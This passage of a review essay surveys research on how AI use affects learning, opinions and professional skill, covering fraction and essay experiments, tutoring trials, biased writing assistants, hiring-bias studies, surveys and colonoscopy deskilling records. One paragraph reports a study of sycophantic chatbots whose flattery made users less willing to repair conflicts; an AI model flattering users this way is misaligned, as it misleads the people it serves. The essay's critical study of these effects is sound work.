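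*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments on fractions and reading, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first experiment, some participants could use GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three, compared with 73% for people who worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

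That comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying from GPT-5. Exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before they had any help. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the one in Turkey. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

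In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 37 people who had access to AI but never used it solved 89%, while people without access solved 77%. Neither of these last two groups used AI, so the 37 were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. Similar differences may explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

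A third experiment, on reading comprehension, gave similar results. In the fraction experiments, pay did not depend on correct answers and the final test began immediately, so some people may have lost interest when the help disappeared. That would be a real effect, but it could pass within an hour.

### When an ordinary chatbot helped

The best evidence that generative AI does not simply harm learning comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The study gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. About half the students could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, with no special instructions to the model.

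The students who had been allowed to use AI then took a test without it, as did the others. They averaged 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) more than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about 76% of the original gain. Their essays were hardly better than the others' while they had AI, but when everyone wrote a second essay without it a week later, the AI group's essays were better in style and more relevant to the question.

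Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. This may explain why their result differs from the one in Turkey. The students in Turkey were meant to learn by solving practice problems, so they learned less when a chatbot solved the problems for them. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students had 35 minutes for both reading and writing an essay, and they were tested on their knowledge of the topic. Offloading some of the writing to the chatbot let them spend more of that time learning about the topic.

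The knowledge test had only five multiple-choice questions, so the average gain was about a third of one question. More students with AI than without it also broke the rules during the first test, although Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain. Students who mainly had AI explain things kept their gains in the test, while those who had it write for them lost their advantage in essay quality once they no longer had AI. Like the programmers, the students chose how to use AI.

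### The EEG study and its critics

The best-known experiment in this field, and one of the weakest, is reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in June 2025. The paper introduced the term "cognitive debt". The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). In a fourth session, 18 of the 54 participants returned and switched conditions, so that ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

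The researchers measured connectivity, which is how strongly the signals from different electrodes were related. Connectivity was generally lowest in the ChatGPT group and highest in the group without tools, and it did not fully recover when ChatGPT users wrote unaided. Fifteen of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

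When the paper attracted wide attention, Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) have since published a detailed critique, *Commentary on Kosmyna*. They calculated that the design needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The EEG analysis also involved up to 1,000 statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if there were no real differences, and Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper whether it had corrected for this consistently.

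They also questioned what the EEG results mean. The study called a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections does not measure how hard a brain is working. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the group without tools. Lower connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or less motivation. People in the fourth session wrote on topics they had already covered, so practice may have affected the results. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which of the two switching groups quoted its essays more accurately in that session.

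The quotation result is more solid. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as 15 of 18 against 2 of 18 less than once in 10,000 experiments. Its meaning is less clear. According to Neon Vagabond's *Seriously?*, a blog post critical of the paper, the ChatGPT group made 97 requests for the essay itself and 43 for guidance or clarification. People naturally find it hard to quote a text they have not written. Stanković and colleagues add that reciting a sentence is a poor test of whether someone has understood an argument, and that the search-engine group, which also relied on a tool, had no such trouble.

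The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that people remember little of an essay a chatbot wrote for them, but it gives no evidence of brain damage. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in which heavy offloading can lead to irreversible decline. However, they call such decline an open question and note that the EEG results concern brain activity during a task.

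### Critical thinking and misplaced confidence

Zhi and colleagues tested reasoning directly by having 393 people read documents of varying reliability about a civic decision and write an essay to justify their choice. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Each essay's score depended mainly on how many sound arguments it used from the documents.

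With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who started on their own, but with 30 minutes, those who started on their own wrote better essays and remembered the documents better. The extra 20 minutes improved the work of those who started on their own but did little for those who had the chatbot from the start.

This is a problem for the view that offloading frees people to think more deeply. Participants who had the chatbot from the start and 30 minutes to work had both the help and the time to do so, but most of the benefit did not appear. Perhaps a ready-made summary gives people less reason to read the originals, or an early answer makes the question seem settled. The experiment measured the quality of one piece of work and memory shortly afterwards, so it does not show that anyone became a worse thinker. But it suggests that people with enough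 time should form their own view before they consult a chatbot.

Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the conditions, even though their essays did. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) examined this gap more closely in a study of 85 people at European universities, who studied a concept and solved a logic puzzle with one of four chatbots. People with a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. People whose chatbot gave guided hints learned the most, without a matching rise in frustration. A version built around "future-self explanations" took more effort, but people who used it judged their own understanding most accurately.

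The ranking of the designs is uncertain because there were only about 21 people per chatbot. The finding of misplaced confidence is better supported, since it also appeared in the much larger Turkish trial. But in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while students without it overestimated the benefit.

### The tutoring trials of 2026

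Laboratory experiments control what people do but last minutes or hours. Trials in schools and universities last longer, and four from 2026 gave very different results:

| Trial | How students used AI | Result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers led the use of Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks | Maths scores up 0.26 |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Pupils had Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
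| A US university, 30 instructors | Students in some sections of a course had an AI tutor | Final grades down 0.37 |
| 19 universities | Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes | Scores in exams without AI up 0.26 to 0.32 |

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026) reports a drop in final grades of 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Final grades often include coursework as well as exams, so they measure unaided skill less directly than a supervised exam does.

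The Tennessee result reflects the effect of access to an AI tutor more than the effect of tutoring. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reported that pupils seldom used the tutor. If 10% of pupils use a tool and gain 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain among all pupils with access is only 0.03, which even a large trial may miss. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers made the tutor part of the lesson. Google DeepMind, which tested its own company's product there, equated the gain with more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students benefited most, as they tended to in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, so AI tutoring may widen gaps between students even where it works.

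The largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce AI immediately or wait a term. The instructors created 33 types of tool, including simulated clients for role-play and tutors that asked questions before giving answers. Most required students to attempt a problem first.

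Li and colleagues compared each class's exam results with those from earlier years, then compared the change in the AI classes with the change in the others. The estimate of 0.26 treats each class as one unit, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.51. They found no clear effect on engagement or satisfaction. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu co-authored both this study and the Turkish trial, so the contrasting results do not come from rival research groups.

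Li and colleagues attribute their positive result to instructors designing the tools, whereas earlier studies imposed one tool on everyone. This can't be the whole explanation. The Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone was one company's product, and the undergraduates whom Contractor and Reyes tested used ordinary ChatGPT, yet both groups gained. Instructors who spend weeks redesigning a course may also teach it better for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Li and colleagues had too few classes to find out which tools worked.

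The measured effect of an AI tool also depends on what it is compared with. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), people who received maths help written by ChatGPT gained 17% from one test to the next, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, compared AI with human tutors. Expert tutors checked and could rewrite every message that the AI drafted for British pupils. These pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils whose tutors worked without AI. The trial had 165 pupils and constant supervision, so it provides little evidence about a chatbot that a child uses alone.

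*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, meaning that any difference was smaller than 0.25 standard deviations. That margin is nearly as large as the whole benefit in Sierra Leone, so one kind of tutor could still be noticeably better.

Three differences between the trials account for much of the disagreement in their results. Tools that make students attempt a problem tend to do better than tools that give them the answer. A tool also helps more when a teacher makes it part of the lesson than when students can ignore it or use it to avoid work. Results also look better when the test measures work that students still did themselves while using the AI. No single trial has varied all three, so this explanation was fitted to existing results and has not yet been used to predict new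 ones.

A Stanford review from November 2026 reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. Of 1,686 papers on AI in education, only 52 (about 3%) could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently.

### From weeks to years

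The longest of these trials followed classes for a term at a time, and most of the laboratory experiments lasted two hours or less. A child who starts school now may use chatbots for more than a decade, and there is no reliable way to calculate the effects of such long use from these short studies.

After one week, 76% of the gain that Contractor and Reyes measured remained. If students kept losing about a quarter of what was left every week, only about 6% (0.76^10) would remain after ten weeks. If they forgot the weakest details first and kept the rest, most of the gain might last for years. A single follow-up test can't distinguish between these possibilities. The same uncertainty applies to losses. The Turkish pupils may have caught up when they revised for their final exams. But maths topics build on one another, so a pupil who never quite learned fractions may also find algebra harder.

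People may also change how they use the tools. For example, a student who fails an exam after copying answers all term has a reason to stop. But this helps only if students notice the problem in time, and the evidence on confidence suggests that many do not.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that combined many experiments, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiments did not test longer periods than those they covered. Žnidarič and colleagues found 584 empirical papers on how digital technology might harm cognition, but only 21 concerned AI, and these relied mostly on people's own reports. They also cite reviews of older technology that found fears of "digital dementia" greatly overstated. That history is a reason for caution about alarming forecasts, although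 language models can write a pupil's essay and television and smartphones could not.

Observational data cover longer periods than the experiments. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of records from the online maths platform ALEKS. They estimated that, in the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems, and their odds of a correct answer in supervised tests fell by 25%. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and the records do not show who used it.

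A trial lasting several years would be hard to run because ChatGPT is free and nearly everyone can use it. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, in sessions of about an hour. Over several years, few students would keep avoiding AI, and the groups assigned to work with and without it would become more alike.

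*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing measurements cannot show whether AI erodes skills across a population. To find out, it proposes that researchers link records of consenting people's AI use to regular tests taken without AI, and randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Such a trial would not need a group that avoids chatbots for years. It could show whether one kind of help leaves people more capable than another, but not how capable they would have been without a chatbot.

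## Experiments on whether users absorb a model's slant

Using a chatbot can change a person's opinions even if it doesn't reduce their skills. If a model leans one way and its users don't notice, its bias affects their thinking too. To test for this, researchers show people biased or opinionated output and then measure the people's own judgements.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. For half of these people, a hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

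People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this, since the fastest writers leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect was clear even among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

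In a survey after the task, 35% of participants who had written alone said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The two assistants shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Few participants noticed the slant; 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed called its suggestions unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, and 86% of the sentences it suggested in full took the intended side. The experiment therefore shows what such an assistant could do, not how GPT-3 affected its ordinary users. The researchers also chose a topic on which few people have firm views.

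*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. The topics included the death penalty and felons' voting rights, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported when the study appeared in a journal in March 2026. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and moved further than when people read similar suggestions as fixed text, so the arguments alone do not explain the effect. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards removed the effect.

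*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such assistants, suggests an explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they saw. Someone with mixed feelings about the death penalty could accept three reasonable points against it and never consider the points in favour. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect.

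Reading alone can influence people. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock pages of search results, some with an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than those who saw none. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than one in the middle.

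A model can also slant its answers towards whatever the user already thinks. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. A commentary in The Transmitter noted that participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Flattery could make users surer of the opinions they already hold, though it probably would not draw them all towards the same one.

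### Biased advice to people who make decisions

Employers often count on a human reviewer to catch bias in an AI system. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard on 528 Americans who acted as recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control their bias.

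Without recommendations, participants selecting applicants for high-status jobs picked mostly White applicants in 49% of trials. The share rose to 75% when the recommendations moderately favoured White applicants and to 90% when they included only White applicants. It fell to 9% when they included only non-White applicants.

These percentages exaggerate the change in which applicants were selected. The analysis left out trials in which someone picked the unqualified applicant, so every remaining choice included two people from one group and one from the other. Even when 90% of choices favored White applicants, they received only about 63% of the places, up from half. The qualified applicants were also so similar that participants could follow the AI without choosing weaker candidates. The experiment does not show whether they would have passed over a clearly better candidate.

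The recommendations could sway even participants who thought them poor, and hiring experience made no measurable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations first seemed to reduce stereotyped choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. People followed the AI whichever group it favoured, so a reviewer may be no better at correcting the newer models that favour Black applicants than the older ones that favoured White applicants.

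*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) also found influence in both directions. In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits to fit strangers' faces, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted stereotypes removed and even reversed the original bias, although it was less influential. It became more persuasive when GPT-3.5 wrote a description of the person instead of just naming traits.

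### Bias that people learn

Following a biased recommendation is different from learning its bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested for learning by tracing a small bias from people to a machine and then to other people. Fifty people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression in each set was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

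A new group then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before they saw the classifier's. Their "sad" answers rose from 50% before they saw any of the classifier's answers to an average of 56% once they did, and to 61% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no such drift.

Those other people were less biased than the classifier, which could have explained the difference, so Glickman and Sharot switched the labels. People who saw the classifier's answers under a human label ended up answering "sad" 55% of the time, and so did people who saw human answers under an AI label. Both the classifier's stronger bias and participants' belief that the answers came from an AI contributed.

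They found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. After people viewed these pictures for 1.5 seconds each, they chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of cases, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase. None of these experiments used a language model, so they support the general mechanism more than any claim about chatbots.

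People can also become more accurate in the same way. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen moved to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

People can continue to repeat an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people diagnose an invented disease from the colours of tissue samples. A simulated AI gave good advice except on one type of sample, where it was always wrong. In one experiment, people with this advice misclassified 35% of those samples, while people without it misclassified 6%. After the AI was removed, the error rates were 18% and 5%. In the next experiment, removing the AI barely lowered the error rate of the people it had advised, from 37% to 33%. People who had first done the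 task well on their own were misled just as much once they began receiving the AI's advice.

In the second experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a short message that AI can be biased and wrong cut errors on the affected samples from about 30% to 17% and, after the AI was turned off, from about 28% to 14%. In a third experiment, people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

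Warnings may have worked in the tissue experiment but not with the writing assistants because the right answer is visible in the sample. A reader who distrusts the label can look at the colours again. Someone writing about the death penalty can't check a suggestion this way, and each suggestion may be reasonable on its own.

### Better stories that are more alike

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some alone and others with one or more ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories with AI ideas also resembled one another more than those written alone. If 100 writers ask the same model for an idea, many will get versions of the same one.

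Later research supports this finding. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues that also found less diversity. Kumar and colleagues found that people who had seen frameworks written by a language model produced a narrower set of ideas even after they stopped using the model. *PAUSE* also cites studies in which more varied AI output or more deliberate use reduced such effects.

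AI suggestions can make people's writing more alike by moving it towards one culture's style. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions included pizza and Christmas, and they moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. An Indian writer can accept a Western description of Diwali without thinking differently about the festival, but readers who know it only from such texts would get a poorer picture of it.

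### How a small slant could grow

Suppose a model slightly favours one side of a public debate. For this to change public opinion, several things have to happen in turn:

| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model's output favours one side or group | Audits have found this in many models |
| Users' texts and decisions move towards it | Jakesch and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues found this with strong biases |
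| Users' own judgements move too | Several experiments found this, within the same session |
| The change lasts for weeks or months | None of these experiments followed people for that long |
| Other people read the users' texts and change their views | People respond to AI text they read, but these experiments did not test texts by influenced users |
| New models learn from the changed texts | Theory and experiments on models support this under some conditions |

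The effect on a whole population's opinion is roughly u × d × r, where u is the share of people who use the model on that topic, d is the average change among them, and r is the proportion of the change that lasts. If u is 30%, d is the 10 percentage points that Jakesch and colleagues found, and r is one half, opinion moves by 1.5 points, which could decide a close referendum. But Jakesch and colleagues used a strongly slanted assistant, the value of r is a guess, and the effects of models that lean in different directions would partly cancel out.

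Whether a bias keeps growing depends on how much the machine amplifies it and what share of the machine's bias people absorb. The bias grows with each round if the product of these two numbers is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the experiment with faces, the classifier turned a human bias of 3.1 points into 15.3, about five times as much. People absorbed 6.4 of those points, or 42%. The product is about 2.1, so another round would roughly double the bias again if both numbers stayed the same.

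In the dot task, people absorbed much less of the bias. The algorithm overestimated by 25 points, but people's own estimates rose by only about 2, or 8% of that. At that rate, a bias would grow only if the machine amplified it more than twelvefold. Glickman and Sharot also found that the classifier amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When they trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. Without amplification, the bias would shrink with each round even if people absorbed 42% of it.

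Runaway growth is therefore possible but not inevitable. The experiment with faces covered only one round, and research on networks with more exchanges is just beginning. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which AI-only groups that revised stories lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better. It also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks.

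### What happens to beliefs afterwards

Most of these experiments took less than half an hour, and a changed answer at the end of a session may not reflect a changed belief. Someone who has just argued that social media is good may want to sound consistent, or may have the arguments for that side fresh in mind. A conversation with a friend could undo the change by the next day.

People who use the same assistant every day might have their views nudged again before the last nudge wears off. In the experiment with faces, bias increased as people saw more of the classifier's answers. But months of use would also give people more chances to notice a slant or switch to another model. Errors partly faded in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments and persisted in the next, but these results don't settle which effect would be stronger.

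A long trial would be ethically difficult if researchers had to give people a biased assistant for everyday decisions. They could instead start with a product that already has a slant, randomly give some users a more balanced version, and survey both groups months later while they aren't using the assistant.

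## Surveys, interviews and before-and-after studies of users

Surveys, interviews and workplace records cover people who use AI in their ordinary lives, unlike most of the experiments on learning, and often cover a much longer period. Many headlines about AI and thinking come from such studies, but many of these studies rely on people's own accounts of how well they think.

### A questionnaire about AI use and critical thinking

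Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviewed 50 of them for *AI Tools in Society*. People who used AI tools more reported less critical thinking. Participants aged 17 to 25 used AI more than older people and had lower critical thinking scores. The article gives no separate correlations for each age group, so it doesn't show that AI affects young people more.

The article says the questionnaire drew partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people evaluate arguments and draw conclusions. But none of the eight critical thinking questions in the printed questionnaire has a right answer. One asks how confident people are that they can tell fake news from real news, so someone who believes false stories but is confident in their judgement would get a high score.

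Four of the eight questions are about how sceptically people treat information from AI. Someone who trusts AI, and therefore uses it a lot, will tend to score low on these even if they reason well about everything else. The questionnaire also defined AI tools broadly. Its examples were virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, with no mention of chatbots, so someone who often accepts a streaming service's film suggestions could count as a heavy user.

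The strength of the result is also unclear, because one table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 and another gives −0.68. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect negative one. The −0.49 may describe a single question, since the text reports −0.494 for how often people evaluate their sources. If the correlation were −0.68, AI use alone would explain 46% of the variation in scores (0.68²), yet a regression on AI use and seven other predictors explained only 24%.

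Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. It did not address the two correlations. The text also cites a table with no row for AI use as evidence that critical thinking varies with AI use.

Gerlich attributed much of the link between AI use and weaker thinking to cognitive offloading. In the statistical model, offloading accounted for 0.25 of the total effect of 0.42, or about 60%. The calculation assumes that AI use leads to offloading, which weakens thinking, but participants answered all the questions at the same time, so the data can't show which came first.

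### How the link could arise without any harm

A survey could find a clear link between AI use and bad reasoning even if AI had no effect on how people reason. Suppose 100 people reason well and 100 reason badly. If 60 of the bad reasoners use AI every day but only 30 of the good ones do, perhaps because the bad reasoners find research harder, then two-thirds of the 90 daily users are bad reasoners, compared with 36% of the other 110 people.

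Age could produce a similar pattern. Young adults may use AI more because they take up new technology sooner, and check sources less because they have had less practice. Gerlich's regression included education as a predictor, but not age. The sample was also unusual, since nearly half of the participants had a doctorate.

### Confidence in AI at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft. Participants described 936 tasks, said whether they had thought critically about each one, and rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves. People may describe particular tasks more reliably than their general habits.

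The workers reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking. For example, a worker who thought critically about 60% of tasks at one level of confidence would do so for about 43% at the next level up. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds.

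Less critical thinking isn't always a mistake. One participant, who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, saw no need to think critically about such a simple task and may have been right. A sales representative with a daily quota had little time to consider the results and may have been letting errors through. The survey results aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

Participants usually said that AI reduced the mental effort of a task, with 72% of ratings for recalling information and 55% of those for evaluating it reporting less effort. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some people confused less effort with less critical thinking. AI also created new work. For example, a nurse had to check a leaflet for diabetic patients, generated with ChatGPT, against her hospital's guidelines.

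Berger (2025) reported in the Fortune article *AI might already be warping our brains* that AI could leave people's judgement "atrophied and unprepared". Those words come from the introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper, where they summarise a 1983 article on automation by Lisanne Bainbridge. Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's abilities, and they state that their analysis does not establish causation. They surveyed only regular users of AI, so they could not compare these users with people who work without it.

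### What daily users say about themselves

For *When AI Thinks for Us* (2026), Zeineb Farhat of ISC Paris interviewed 45 people aged 18 to 25 in France who used ChatGPT every day. Petrova (2026) described the results in *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation*. Some participants said their attention spans felt shorter and they had trouble remembering information. Many had begun to doubt their own judgement and wanted ChatGPT's approval even for the wording of a basic email. One felt "completely paralyzed" when the service went down.

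Other users used ChatGPT to summarise dense texts or get past writer's block, then developed the ideas themselves. They felt more confident and less anxious about difficult tasks.

Long interviews can reveal effects that no one had thought to measure, such as the need for approval, but they can't show how common those effects are, especially when the sample is 45 people from one country and one age group. Farhat interviewed only daily users, so the word "linked" in Petrova's headline suggests a comparison with lighter users that the study did not make.

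The interviews didn't test memory either. One student, who had stopped taking and reviewing notes and now asked ChatGPT for facts when needed, felt that their memory had become weaker. But anyone who stops reviewing their notes will remember less of a course, even if their ability to memorise hasn't changed.

People's ratings of their own thinking can also miss a real effect. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, these ratings hardly differed between conditions, although essay quality did. Self-reports could therefore either exaggerate or hide the harm from AI.

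### Doctors before and after AI

Medical records avoid the problem of self-report. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the large intestine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for this task in late 2021. The software, which is not a language model, marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction.

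The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In about three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In about three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, gave the relative drop, which sounds larger.

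The researchers didn't randomise this comparison, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, for instance, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 60% to 50%, the overall rate would drop from 27.3% to 25.2% without any change in skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the association with AI remained about as strong. They could not adjust for differences missing from the records, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients.

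Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). It rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. These totals count only diagnostic examinations. If the extra examinations replaced screening appointments, the doctors may have been no busier than before, but they may have been seeing different patients.

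The results with AI switched on also make deskilling harder to establish. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. A change in patients or working conditions could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without the software, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was small enough to be due to chance.

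Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that if regular use of AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. In their data, AI seems to add three points when assisted work is compared with unaided work in the same months, but to subtract three when it is compared with work from the months before.

Some of the drop may also have been a return to normal. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, saw it fall by 12.1 points, and a centre will probably do worse in winter after an unusually good autumn anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists the season itself as another possible explanation. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer risk, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

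### Following the same people for longer

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used a similar tool, while they used it and after they stopped. The study ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

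| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days without AI) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after they stopped using AI) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after they stopped using AI) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in skill after the doctors stopped using AI. For the experienced doctors, however, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a drop nearly as large as the Polish one could have gone undetected.

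The Polish study also tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result might reflect reduced attention on days without AI rather than a lasting loss of skill.

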